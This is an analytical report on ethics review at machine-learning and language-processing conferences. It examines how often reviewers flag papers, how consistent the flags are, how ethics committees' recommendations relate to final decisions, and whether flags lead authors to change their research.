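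At NAACL 2021, technical reviewers flagged 143 of 1,797 main-track submissions (8%), along with nine industry papers and four demonstration papers. The ethics chairs, Emily Bender and Karën Fort, removed the flags that had no real justification, which left 113 papers for their committee to review.

Bender and Fort then made recommendations on 30 papers, because the track chairs had already marked the others as "reject" or "maybe reject". They recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 conditionally and rejecting four. The ACL table lists these recommendations, but other people made the decisions.

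*Takeaways @ NAACL 2021*, by the program chairs (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021), lists 13 papers that the ethics chairs recommended for conditional acceptance, presumably because it counts only the main track. The program chairs conditionally accepted seven of them. Six met the conditions, and the conference rejected the seventh. The program chairs did not explain what happened to the other six recommended papers. They also noted that some of the four papers recommended for rejection had failed on technical grounds.

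NAACL's program chairs found the ethics committee's advice hard to act on. When the committee cited one part of a website's terms of service against a paper, the authors would cite another. The committee sometimes objected to how a team had paid annotators or used data even though the team's IRB had approved the study. The chairs' *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) concluded that a conference committee was the wrong body to check ethical compliance and should rely on IRBs and universities' legal departments. The ethics chairs replied that an IRB decides whether researchers should carry out a study, while ethics review decides whether a conference should publish it. The program chairs thought these were essentially the same question.

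At ACL 2024, the gap between recommendations and decisions was even larger. In ACL Rolling Review, authors get their reviews before choosing whether to submit the paper with those reviews to a particular conference, which is called "committing" it. An ethics committee can therefore assess many papers that its conference never decides on.

According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers that year, and the ethics chairs thought 75 needed a full ethics review. Some of these dropped out, and the committee reached a verdict on 56. It found no issue in one paper, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27 (the chairs also give 26), and recommended rejecting four. At most 26 of the 51 papers with minor or major issues can have been conditionally accepted, because authors committed only 26 of them to the conference, although the ACL table lists all 51 as conditional acceptances.

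One of the four papers recommended for rejection was committed to ACL, which rejected it. Of the seven committed papers with major issues, ACL rejected four, accepted two for the main conference and accepted one for Findings, a companion publication for good papers that miss the main programme. It based the three acceptances on the authors' responses and the senior area chairs' recommendations, and the ethics committee could only repeat its concerns in its feedback to the authors. ACL accepted 12 of the 19 committed papers with minor issues. A serious ethical finding didn't rule out publication, though seven papers are too few to tell whether it made rejection more likely.

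Ethical concerns can also affect decisions at a conference with a zero in the table. ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) describes an ethics committee that considered only papers on course for acceptance and rejected none of them. Its chairs said they would have rejected several others, but the technical reviewers had already done so because of flaws in the methods, some of them connected with the ethical problems. An area chair also rejected one paper for ethical reasons during the ordinary review. The program chairs asked the ethics chairs whether to treat this as an ethics rejection, and they let the area chair's decision stand, partly to avoid implying that only the ethics committee could reject a paper for such reasons.

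The last column adds up to 26 ethics rejections across the ten conferences, but several of these are certainly miscounted. The table lists two for EMNLP 2023, but the chairs noted that the conference ultimately rejected no papers for ethical reasons. Three of the four listed for ACL 2024 never came before the conference. The ten listed for ACL 2025 would be the most at any conference here, but they may also be recommendations rather than final rejections.

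EMNLP 2020's six came from just 15 papers handled by the ethics chairs, whom the organisers recruited only after the technical reviews were finished. Fourteen of the 15 were conditionally accepted or rejected on ethics grounds. As at NeurIPS that year, the few papers that reached ethics review usually had a problem that somebody thought the authors had to fix. Results were much milder in later years, partly because the committees read many more papers.

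Even ethics chairs may know little about the outcome. At EACL 2026, the ethics chair entered zero for both conditional acceptances and rejections but was not sure, having first met the program chairs after authors had received their decisions. At that meeting, the program chairs said they had made no conditional acceptances. Some area chairs may still have taken the ethics reviews into account.

### What the flags are about

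NeurIPS has published three years of data on the areas of concern that reviewers selected for flagged main-track papers. The final column uses the correct total for 2023.

| Area | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Share of flagged papers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 | 31% |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 | 23% |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 | 21% |
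| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 | 19% |
| Research integrity | 47 | 56 | 63 | 16% |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 | 15% |
| Failure to comply with the Code of Ethics | – | – | 53 | 13% |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 | 10% |

In 2021, reviewers worried most about harmful applications and privacy. By 2023, they worried much more about bias than about either. This could reflect a change in the papers, in the reviewers or in the form. The categories are also too broad to show what reviewers objected to. "Privacy and security" could mean a dataset of medical records or an attack on a commercial product.

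Bengio and colleagues list common problems. Some papers described systems that could produce fake text, faces or voices, or identify people by their faces, without much thought about how others might use them. Some authors trained models on datasets that the creators had already withdrawn, such as Tiny Images. Some attacked publicly deployed systems without properly telling the operators before publishing. Others collected information about people without regard for consent, or appeared to have exploited the crowdworkers who labelled their data.

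Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. About 22% of the reviews raised policy questions, such as a paper's failure to document IRB approval or discuss harms. About 70% raised issues that needed more judgment. One reviewer of a paper on voice conversion worried that white supremacists could use the technology to harass people.

Two thirds of the ethics reviews recommended adding something to the paper, usually a discussion or documentation, and only 6% recommended removing anything. One of these reviews asked the authors to drop their experiments on predicting whether people were attractive. About half of all the reviews asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and about a quarter asked them to take steps to reduce the harm.

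The problems were probably more serious than these reviews suggest, because Liu and colleagues could not see the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers, which may include the one that NeurIPS rejected on ethical grounds.

The reviews also help explain why so few flags lead to a penalty. In 14 of the 96, the ethics reviewer said the problem affected a whole area of research. One reviewer wrote that the use of two large image datasets was a question that "should not be assigned to a single set of authors". Another accepted that better image generators could be misused but saw nothing special about the paper's generator. A reviewer who reasons like this can take a concern seriously and still have no reason to hold back the particular paper, especially when similar papers have already been published.

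Many of the same problems arise at language-processing conferences. At ACL-IJCNLP 2021, the committee found that about 115 papers raised common issues that did not need a detailed review. It wrote and reused standard passages on dual use, crowdworkers' pay, privacy and copyright. At NAACL, most authors with conditionally accepted papers had to explain how they had treated human subjects, what their IRB had approved, or whether they had followed the terms of the websites they took data from. In one sample letter, authors were instead asked to discuss who would be harmed if their system failed, whether it worked equally well for marginalised groups, and what malicious uses regulators should know about.

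By 2024, large language models had created some new versions of these problems. The ACL chairs pointed out that researchers who use MIMIC, a collection of health records, have agreed not to share the data with third parties. A team could break this agreement without realizing it if they process the records with a commercial model through an API such as OpenAI's. Attacks on language models were another frequent subject, and the chairs wanted researchers to report weaknesses to the company that makes the model before publishing, as is usual in computer security.

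Conferences therefore require less than ethics reviewers sometimes recommend. The most common condition on record is writing a better discussion. In 2020, NeurIPS made some authors remove datasets. In 2021, its ethics reviewers also proposed further experiments, different data and restrictions on releasing data or code, but Bengio and colleagues do not specify which of these became conditions for the eight papers.

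### Why datasets papers attract more flags

In 2023, reviewers flagged 11% of submissions to the NeurIPS datasets track and 3.2% of those to the main track. The gap was wider in 2022, whichever set of figures is right. The datasets track began in 2021 with a separate review process, and the organisers added ethics review after that process had started. Ten papers were flagged, and NeurIPS rejected one of them partly for ethical reasons.

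The rate is higher mainly because many datasets contain information about people. Luccioni and colleagues list consent, privacy, anonymity, biometrics, data storage and web scraping among the concerns raised in 2022. A reviewer can see these problems in the paper without predicting how the work will be used. If the voice-copying team submitted its podcast recordings as a dataset, the speakers' lack of consent would be a problem with the paper's main contribution. In a main-track paper about the model, a reviewer interested in the architecture might overlook the paragraph on training data.

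Missing documentation, such as where the data came from, gives reviewers another reason to object or ask for help. The datasets track asks authors to describe their data in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. NeurIPS reported that 11.9% of the descriptions in 2025 initially lacked licence information. Few authors used the optional extension for recording how they collected the data, what biases it has and whether it contains sensitive material.

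The datasets track's flag rate at NeurIPS fell between 2022 and 2023, and the conference has only partly explained why. According to its later figures, the number of flagged papers went from 112 to 107 while submissions more than doubled. The ethics chairs attributed the fall to researchers paying more attention to ethics. The growing track may also have attracted more papers that involve no personal data, such as tests of language models' mathematical ability. NeurIPS has not published separate flag rates for the two tracks since then.

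The only published breakdown of how serious confirmed problems were at NeurIPS also comes from this track. In 2022, reviewers flagged 81 datasets papers, and the ethics review confirmed problems in 31 of them, about 7% of the track's submissions. Luccioni and colleagues rated two cases as minor, 25 as serious and four as severe. For the severe cases, they gave the area chairs written reasons to reject the paper or accept it only conditionally. The track chairs made the final decisions, which NeurIPS has not published.

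## Do reviewers flag the right papers?

Whether a paper gets an ethics review depends a lot on who reads it. In 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same 882 papers, and when one flagged a paper, the other had only about a 13% chance of flagging it too. Many flags involve no ethical problem, and organisers have found clear problems that no reviewer flagged. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test since.

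### The 2021 consistency experiment

NeurIPS ran the experiment to find out how much luck affects which papers it accepts, and the figures on ethics flags are a by-product. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The program chairs picked 10% of submissions at random, gave each one two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, and split these people at random into two committees. Each committee reviewed its own copy of the paper without knowing that another existed. When the authors received the first reviews, 882 of these papers were still under review.

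The committees flagged 23 of the original copies and 22 of the duplicates. Only three papers received a flag on both.

| | Duplicate flagged | Duplicate not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Original not flagged | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

Some overlap would occur even if the committees flagged papers at random. The first set of committees flagged 2.6% of all papers, so by chance they would have flagged about 0.6 of the 22 papers that the second set flagged. The actual overlap was five times that, but still very small.

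The committees agreed on 843 papers, or 95.6%, but flags are so rare that committees flagging at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on 95.0%. Cohen's kappa accounts for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. A kappa of 0 means the committees did no better than chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. Here it is (95.58 − 95.03) / (100 − 95.03), or about 0.11.

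The committees were much more consistent about which papers to accept. They disagreed on 23% of papers, whereas random decisions would have led to 35% disagreement, so kappa was about 0.35. When one committee accepted a paper, the other also accepted it about half the time.

It may be fairer to compare flagging with another rare choice, the selection of papers to highlight as talks or "spotlights". The two sets of committees picked 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three, for a kappa of about 0.08. Reviewers were therefore about as inconsistent at flagging papers as at picking the best ones. The inconsistency is harder to excuse for flags, because whether a paper uses a withdrawn dataset is a matter of fact, while picking the best papers is partly a matter of taste.

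### How much three papers can show

All these calculations depend on three shared papers. Kappa would have been about 0.07 with two shared papers and about 0.20 with five. A 95% confidence interval for the 13% figure runs from roughly 3% to 34%.

Despite this uncertainty, the committees probably agreed more often than they would have by chance, because random flagging would produce three or more shared papers only about 2% of the time. But their agreement was still poor, because even at the top of the interval, one committee would not have flagged about two thirds of the papers that the other flagged.

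The experiment cannot show whether reviewers are more consistent about serious problems. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not describe the three shared papers. If those had the worst problems, and most of the other 39 flags were trivial or mistaken, flagging worked better than a kappa of 0.11 suggests. It was also the first year NeurIPS had public ethics guidelines, so reviewers had little experience applying them.

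### Flags usually come from one reviewer

The rest of that year's submissions show a similar pattern. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers, but according to Bengio and colleagues, 97% of flagged papers were flagged by only one reviewer, and just eight by more than one. If reviewers had assigned the same number of flags at random, about three papers would have received more than one, so reviewers again agreed slightly more often than chance would predict.

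The 97% figure probably overstates the disagreement. One flag is enough to send a paper to ethics review, so a reviewer who sees a colleague's flag during the discussion has little reason to add another. Reviewers of the other copy in the experiment could not see that flag. This may be why a second committee was more likely to repeat a flag than a fellow reviewer was, although the difference could also be due to chance.

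A flag can be right even if only one reviewer raises it. Perhaps only one of the voice-copying paper's four reviewers knows what consent researchers normally get from people they record. The other three may have missed the problem rather than dismissed it. In that case, the paper gets an ethics review only if the conference happens to assign it to someone with that knowledge.

In a newer study of ICLR, Nishi and colleagues closely read the review histories of 25 papers that were flagged, then rejected or withdrawn, and later resubmitted. For most of these papers, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the others discussed technical matters. The researchers chose the papers to cover different kinds of concern and response, so the sample can't show how common this pattern is at ICLR as a whole.

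### Ethics reviewers agree more often

Ethics reviewers have an easier task than technical reviewers, because someone has already flagged a possible problem in the paper. In 2021, 202 flagged papers received two ethics reviews each. For 61% of these papers, at least one ethics reviewer saw no ethical issue, and in 42% of those cases the other reviewer saw one.

| What the two ethics reviewers concluded | Share of the 202 papers | Approximate number |
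|---|---|---|
| Both saw an issue | 39% | 79 |
| One saw an issue and the other did not | 26% | 52 |
| Neither saw an issue | 35% | 71 |

This gives a kappa of about 0.49, far higher than for the flags. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because kappa depends partly on how common a judgment is, and ethics reviewers could have influenced each other in their shared discussion. Still, most of the inconsistency seems to arise before ethics reviewers see a paper.

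Ethics reviewers agreed less about whether authors had dealt with a problem adequately. For 82% of the papers, at least one ethics reviewer said the authors had not acknowledged the issue. In 43% of those cases, the other reviewer thought they had acknowledged it adequately. By this count, the two reviewers disagreed on about 35% of papers, which gives a kappa of only about 0.23.

Something was probably wrong with that question, however. Neither reviewer saw an issue in 35% of papers, yet at least one reported an unacknowledged issue in 82%. These figures add up to 117%, so for at least 17% of papers, both reviewers must have said there was no issue while at least one also reported an unacknowledged issue. This may be because some reviewers left a box empty.

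Ethics reviewers also did not have to read the whole paper. Bengio and colleagues found that authors' checklist answers did not point reviewers to enough of the relevant text, and that it was hard to judge without a full reading whether authors had reflected properly. Two reviewers who had read different parts of a paper could easily disagree about what it left out.

Even a thorough ethics reviewer may not address the concern that led to the flag. Liu and colleagues compared the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021 with the flags and found that about 90% discussed at least one of the flagged issues. They counted an ethics review as a match if the technical reviewer had given no reason for the flag, so the true figure is probably lower. In one case, a technical reviewer worried that a funding source had not been kept anonymous, and the ethics reviewer did not mention it.

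### Flags without an ethical problem

In about a third of the flagged papers that two ethics reviewers checked in 2021, neither reviewer saw an issue. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers they simply didn't like, for example because the results were poorly presented. Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of all submissions, which is consistent with reviewers often flagging weak papers.

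Reviewers don't always flag a paper because they dislike it. In at least one of the ICLR cases that Nishi and colleagues read, the reviewer who emphasised ethics gave the paper a 6, while the reviewers who didn't flag it gave it a 4 or 5.

Other false positives involved real misconduct that should have been handled outside ethics review. The 2021 form listed plagiarism by mistake, and Liu and colleagues quote two ethics reviewers who pointed out that it was not their job. NeurIPS seems to have been slow to correct this. A later form, quoted in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), still lists plagiarism as a reason for ethics review, even though it includes the Code of Ethics that NeurIPS adopted in 2023.

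Conferences have counted false positives in different ways:

| Conference | Papers checked | Papers with no ethical issue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 | 202 with two ethics reviews | About 71, according to both reviewers | 35% |
| NeurIPS 2022, main track | 419 flagged | At least 103 | At least 25% |
| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 81 flagged | 50 | 62% |
| EMNLP 2023 | 83 flagged | 13 | 16% |
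| ACL 2024 | 56 that passed a first check | 1 | 2% |
| ACL 2025 | 154 that received ethics review | 24 | 16% |

NeurIPS reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without selecting an area of concern. Luccioni and colleagues read all 115 and found a possible ethical issue in only 12, so the other 103 were flagged by mistake. They did not report how many of the remaining 304 flags were mistaken, so at least 25% of all 419 flags were.

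In the datasets track, reviewers selected an area of concern for each of the 81 flagged papers, but 50 of those papers had no apparent issue.

The figures for the ACL conferences look better partly because ethics chairs screen the flags first. In 2024, ACL's chairs set aside nearly three quarters of the flags and handled about 10 more themselves by commenting on minor issues. In 2025, the chairs sent a larger share on to ethics review, which may be why more of the reviewed papers had no real issue.

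Alikhani and Prabhakaran reported in 2024 that "a huge majority" of ethics flags at ACL Rolling Review came without a justification, or with one such as "None" or "No ethical concerns". Reviewers also flagged papers for lacking an ethics section, which is optional, or for an incomplete checklist, which the action editor can handle.

Reviewers who do give a reason often cite the paper's subject instead of a problem with it. Alikhani and Prabhakaran list several misconceptions, including that all papers with human annotators need an ethics review, and that all papers on medicine, law or education do. Some reviewers even flag papers for being about ethics. A medical paper whose authors followed the regulations and described their precautions may need no further review.

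Some flags that ethics chairs set aside concern real problems that the technical reviewer could raise directly with the authors. The chairs can also make mistakes, and no one seems to have tested how often their quick first check misses a problem.

### Problems that nobody flagged

False negatives are harder to count, because nobody looks closely at the ethics of most unflagged papers. In 2021, the NeurIPS program chairs searched submissions for the names of withdrawn datasets and for words related to surveillance and to generating faces or voices. They found papers that should have had an ethics review. That year's form required reviewers to answer "yes" or "no" on whether a paper needed one, so the reviewers of these papers had apparently all answered "no".

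The ethics chairs repeated the search in 2022, using terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition", and again found papers with clear ethical issues that reviewers had missed. Neither group published the number of missed papers.

A keyword search works well for finding papers that use a withdrawn dataset, since authors normally name their data, and it would also find the voice-copying paper. It is much worse at finding omissions, because a paper that never mentions consent or crowdworkers' pay may contain no word that the search would catch. Organisers can also only choose keywords for problems they already know about, so these searches mostly find more examples of familiar problems.

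Reviewers may miss a withdrawn dataset because its use looks normal. Liu and colleagues quote a team that agreed to replace the withdrawn Tiny Images dataset and said it had used the images only because an ICLR 2021 paper had. Authors can reasonably take a published paper as a sign that its data is acceptable, so one missed problem can lead to others.

The consistency experiment gives a rough idea of how many problems reviewers miss. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. The two sets of committees flagged 23 and 22 papers, with 3 flagged by both. If every flag was correct and every problem was equally easy to spot, the same method gives 23 × 22 / 3, or about 169 problem papers among the 882, of which the committees together found 42.

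But many flags are mistaken. If half of each committee's flags were wrong but the three they shared were right, the estimate would fall to about 42 problem papers, of which the committees found about 20. Neither estimate is reliable, since both depend on just those three papers and some problems are harder to spot than others. Still, they suggest that two full committees can easily miss more than half of the problems together.

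Area chairs have not been much of a backup either. At NAACL in 2021, the ethics chairs expected area chairs to refer more papers after reading the reviews, but NAACL reports that the area chairs referred only a couple. The ethics chairs partly blamed how they had set up the review software. They also thought that catching every unethical paper would be impossible, or at least extremely impractical.

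### What conferences changed

Most remedies deal with false positives. In 2023, NeurIPS required main-track reviewers to select an area of concern when flagging a paper, which should have prevented the unexplained flags of 2022. But NeurIPS did not report how many of the 2023 flags were justified, so there is no direct evidence that the rule made flagging more accurate.

A written reason is more useful to an ethics reviewer than a category. In 2022, ethics reviewers sometimes struggled to identify the problem because technical reviewers had no way to add comments to a flag. The chairs reported a suggestion to make an explanation compulsory. ICML asks for one, although the 2026 form in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* labels the field "optional". That may only mean that reviewers can skip it if they flag nothing.

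Reviewers don't always give a useful explanation when one is required. Even though ACL Rolling Review required reviewers to justify their flags, many entered "None". ACL advises its ethics chairs to treat these flags as false, and the chairs need not reply to them. At NAACL, the chairs went back to the reviewers and asked them to either explain a flag or remove it. This probably kept some real concerns from being dismissed, but it takes more time at a conference with hundreds of flags.

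Stricter rules may also discourage useful flags. Of the 115 unexplained flags at NeurIPS in 2022, 12 were on papers with a possible ethical issue. A reviewer who feels uneasy about a paper but can't say why might not flag it under the newer rules. When nine in ten unexplained flags are mistaken, losing a few good ones may be acceptable, but organisers should then find another way to look for the problems those flags would have caught.

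NeurIPS has done less about papers that reviewers should flag but don't. Bengio and colleagues recommended better training for reviewers and a systematic search early in the process, so that papers with common problems would go to ethics review automatically. The 2022 organisers repeated the keyword search and added the list of withdrawn datasets to the guidelines. NeurIPS does not appear to have reported on any search since then. ICLR's organisers hold meetings to discuss unflagged papers, but these help only if someone there has already noticed a problem.

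### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No conference appears to have measured agreement on ethics flags in 2025 or 2026. The newest ACL figures are about false positives, and even these are limited. At EACL 2026, for example, half of the flagged papers received no ethics review, and ACL gives no reason in its table. Nishi and colleagues suspect that new reviewers would often not raise the same concern about a resubmitted paper, but they did not measure this.

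The best data on whether reviewers flag the right papers are five years old. Since 2021, NeurIPS has more than doubled in size, adopted its Code of Ethics and changed its review form. Clearer rules may have made reviewers more consistent, but rapid growth may also have brought in many inexperienced reviewers. The higher flag rate in 2024 doesn't show whether consistency improved, because reviewers can flag more papers without agreeing on which ones.

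Repeating the whole experiment would take a lot of work, since the 2021 version increased the reviewing workload by about 10%. NeurIPS could learn more about false negatives with much less work by giving ethics reviewers a random sample of unflagged papers. If each of the 641 ethics reviewers in 2025 had read one extra paper, 320 papers could have received two opinions each. If 5% of unflagged papers had a problem, the sample would have contained about 16 such papers.

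## Does an ethics flag change the research?

An ethics flag often leads authors to change what they write about their research, but much less often leads them to change the research itself. In what appears to be the only study to follow flagged papers after rejection, 17% of those that reappeared had new methods or procedures that addressed the reviewer's concern. It is unclear how many of those changes were made because of the flag.

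If a reviewer flags the voice-copying paper, the team could add a page about fraud. It could also change the work, for example by replacing the podcasts with recordings of people who agreed to take part, or by keeping the model private. Or it could drop voice copying and build a detector for copied voices. There is some evidence on whether flags lead to added discussion, less on whether they change data, experiments or release, and almost none on whether they lead anyone to pick a different project.

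### Tracing rejected papers

Nishi and colleagues studied what authors do once the reviewers who raised a concern have no more say over the paper. They looked for later public versions of the 1,857 flagged ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026 that were rejected or withdrawn.

The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for variants of each paper's title, its authors' surnames and distinctive terms from its abstract. A search for exact titles would have missed many resubmissions, because authors often change a paper's title, abstract or co-authors before trying again. The researchers ranked the 6,618 candidates by similarity to the original and by publication year, and kept the 601 best matches. They then read each pair of papers and discarded 155 pairs that they could not confirm as the same project. That left 446 resubmissions, 24% of the papers they had set out to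 trace.

For each pair, they found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They classified consent, oversight, access and release as procedures, and data, models, evaluations and experimental design as methods.

| Change related to the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly in the wording, such as limitations, claims or discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
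| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

The 76 papers in the last three rows make up the 17%. Some of their authors obtained consent or IRB review, removed identifying information, or restricted access to their data. Others added safety evaluations or new ways of annotating data. Most authors changed both procedures and methods.

### How much the flag explains

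Nishi and colleagues did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones. Authors often improve a rejected paper before resubmitting it, and some would have added a safety evaluation without a flag. If 10% of similar unflagged papers gained the same kinds of safeguards, flags would explain only about seven of the 17 percentage points. The researchers could have looked for a comparison group among ICLR's other rejected papers, which are also public.

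Some apparent changes may also be late reporting. A paper that mentions IRB approval only in its second version may describe approval that the team had from the start. The researchers read 25 cases closely and classed six as practices that already existed. They don't say how often this happened among all 446 papers. Four of them did the coding and met regularly to keep their labels consistent, but they don't report how often they agreed.

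Flags may be more effective than they look, because many are mistaken and give authors nothing to fix. In 2021, two ethics reviewers agreed that there was no issue in about 35% of the NeurIPS papers they both checked. If the same share of these 446 flags were mistaken, and all the changes were in the remaining papers, about 26% of authors with a real problem changed their research.

The reviewer may also have asked only for better discussion. In that case, an author who adds a thoughtful page on misuse has done everything the reviewer wanted, but still counts among the 83% who did not change their methods or procedures. Nishi and colleagues accept that such revisions can improve a paper. The 49% is a better measure of how many authors visibly ignored the concern.

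The other 1,411 papers are a bigger gap. The researchers acknowledge that some authors may have abandoned a project because of a flag, which would be a large effect they could not see. Their search relied on similar titles and abstracts, so it was more likely to miss projects that authors had thoroughly redesigned. Also, 1,100 of the 2,498 flags came from the 2026 conference, whose rejected papers had less than a year to reappear. Those that reappeared soonest would have left their authors the least time for new experiments.

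ICLR does not send every flagged paper to an ethics specialist, and in 2023 it gave priority to papers with better scores, so many of the rejected papers in the study had probably received only a technical reviewer's flag and comments. Nishi and colleagues expect the same pattern at NeurIPS and ICML, though the numbers may differ, because authors there face a similar cycle of reviews, replies and decisions. But since 2021 NeurIPS has intended flagged papers to get an ethics review even if they are heading for rejection. A specialist's detailed advice might have more effect than a reviewer's flag, but authors might also ignore it.

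The study is good evidence that authors who resubmit seldom rework the part of the project that a reviewer flagged. It is much weaker evidence of how many projects overall have changed because of a flag.

### Concessions that disappear

The 25 review histories suggest why so little changes. Nishi and colleagues chose them to cover different outcomes, including 11 papers with apparent changes to the research and eight with none. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length while reviewers could still raise their scores, and made partial concessions that did not appear in the later version. Several treated the concern as a dispute about the customs of their field or the background a reader needed, rather than as a reason to change the work.

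The researchers did not count how many authors dropped a concession. If the voice-copying team promised to let speakers remove their recordings but left this out of its next submission, it might have been insincere, forgotten, or decided that the new reviewers would not care.

They also invited 25 authors to half-hour interviews, and three accepted. One said the resubmission was "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics, and complained that reviewers kept objecting to text the team had already removed. Another, who compared review to a coin flip, had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

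The remaining author is harder to fit into this account. The team cut the part of the paper that reviewers disliked, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation. The author accepted several criticisms as fair but described the central one as a matter of presentation, and called peer review "an editorial process". But recruiting 5,000 people is substantial research. It is also unclear whether the team made any of these changes in response to the ethics flag, since most of the quoted remarks from all three interviews are about peer review in general.

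Nishi and colleagues conclude that authors revise papers to get them published but don't see the criticism as a reason to redirect their research. Three interviews are too few to establish this, but the comparison of the papers is consistent with it. Their main proposal is that authors should confidentially tell the next conference about an earlier flag and whether they changed the research or disagreed with the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then take a fresh look at the problem.

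### What authors promised at NeurIPS in 2021

Liu and colleagues examined the earlier half of this process in the 96 public ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021. Authors answered 56 of them and were always open to at least some of the reviewer's suggestions. One team agreed that algorithms for extracting other people's models were dangerous and promised to say so in the final version. Another denied ignoring the effects on society but offered to discuss surveillance and social robotics.

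Authors also defended their work. In 15 of the 56 answers they pointed to its benefits, in 12 they narrowed its intended uses, and in 11 they corrected something the ethics reviewer had written. One team hoped that other researchers would use its model but did not want anyone to put it into a product, a restriction that is hard to enforce once the model is public.

Most of these promises were about the paper's text, as expected when the ethics reviews mostly asked for more discussion. Authors also rarely took steps to reduce a harm on their own initiative. Liu and colleagues read 231 impact statements from the same conference and found 26 that proposed a way to reduce a harm and five whose authors had already acted to reduce one.

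They studied what authors said they would do and did not compare those promises with the final papers. NeurIPS checked the changes only for the eight conditionally accepted papers. Their authors met the conditions, so the review did change the published papers, though Bengio and colleagues don't say how many of the changes went beyond the text.

Security conferences face the same limit. One researcher interviewed for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) thought that reviewers cannot determine whether a team did its research ethically, only whether "they address the ethics issues in their write-up". A conference can require such a write-up, and USENIX Security made ethics sections compulsory for 2025. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), reports that the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first cycle, mainly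 because the section was missing. Several of the 20 researchers interviewed for that paper warned that too many rules would encourage people to have a language model write the section.

### Replies, acceptances and withdrawals

NeurIPS has published response, acceptance and withdrawal rates for flagged papers only for 2021. Authors answered 140 of the 452 ethics reviews that year, or 31%. Many had little reason to answer, because the ethics reviews arrived after the initial response period, when authors had already seen their scores. Some of the reviews also reported no problem.

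Authors were more likely to answer reviews when they still had something to gain. They answered 58% of the 96 public reviews that Liu and colleagues read, and most of those papers had been accepted. Subtracting these from the totals shows that authors whose reviews stayed private answered 84 of 356, or about 24%. The two teams may have counted slightly different sets of reviews, but the gap is large. It fits the pattern at ICLR, where authors were most willing to make concessions while reviewers could still help them.

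NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers that year, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% overall. Bengio and colleagues point out that the real differences are larger, because the overall figures include papers that never reached a reviewer and so could not have been flagged.

Some reviewers flagged papers that were likely to fail anyway, so the published rates don't show that flags caused the rejections and withdrawals. An author with three low scores and a flag, for example, may withdraw because of the scores. Flags may have tipped some close decisions, but the rates don't distinguish those papers from weak ones.

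NeurIPS could have used its 2021 consistency experiment, in which two committees reviewed the same papers, to study whether ethics flags lead to rejection. In 39 cases, only one committee flagged the paper. If the flagging committees rejected these papers more often than the other committees did, the quality of the papers could not explain the difference. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a reviewer who dislikes a paper may both score it low and flag it, and 39 papers would reveal only a large effect. NeurIPS does not appear to have published this comparison.

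### Choosing a different project

The 2021 organisers hoped that researchers whose papers were rejected would use the ethics reviews in later versions. Outsiders cannot check whether this worked at NeurIPS, since the ethics reviews of most rejected papers are private. They would also need to follow the authors, because a team that gave up voice copying after a flag would not resubmit its paper, but its next few papers might be on a different subject. Comparing the later work of flagged authors with that of similar unflagged authors would be a reasonable test, but nobody seems to have tried it.

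Changes in how a whole field writes about ethics are also weak evidence of whether an ethics flag changes the research. Hantke and colleagues found that, over the years up to 2024, more papers at the four leading security conferences mentioned ethics. They warn that the increase may only reflect the growth of subfields that already paid attention to ethics, such as research on how people use security tools.

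Because ethics flags come after the work is finished, they probably have little influence on which projects researchers choose. NAACL's ethics chairs noted in 2021 that an ethics section cannot repair an experiment on data collected in violation of people's privacy, and they urged researchers to think about ethics at the outset.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which researchers must complete before they receive grants from a large AI institute there. Applicants describe the main risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from fields such as philosophy, medicine and computer science then reads the proposals that the institute wants to fund, and can ask for changes. For example, a team planning software to keep students from dropping out might realise that the software would favour the students who are easiest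 to keep, and recruit a collaborator who studies marginalised learners.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The 58% isn't comparable with the 17% at ICLR, because researchers may overstate the influence of a panel that controls their funding, whereas Nishi and colleagues compared the papers themselves. The survey was about project design, so it also doesn't show that anyone chose a different project. Still, an applicant who accepts the panel's advice can change a plan instead of repeating months of work.

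### Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford

Conference review might still reach projects early if it led universities and companies to set up their own reviews. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had launched similar efforts, "citing the NeurIPS ethics review process as an impetus". Little public evidence supports this claim.

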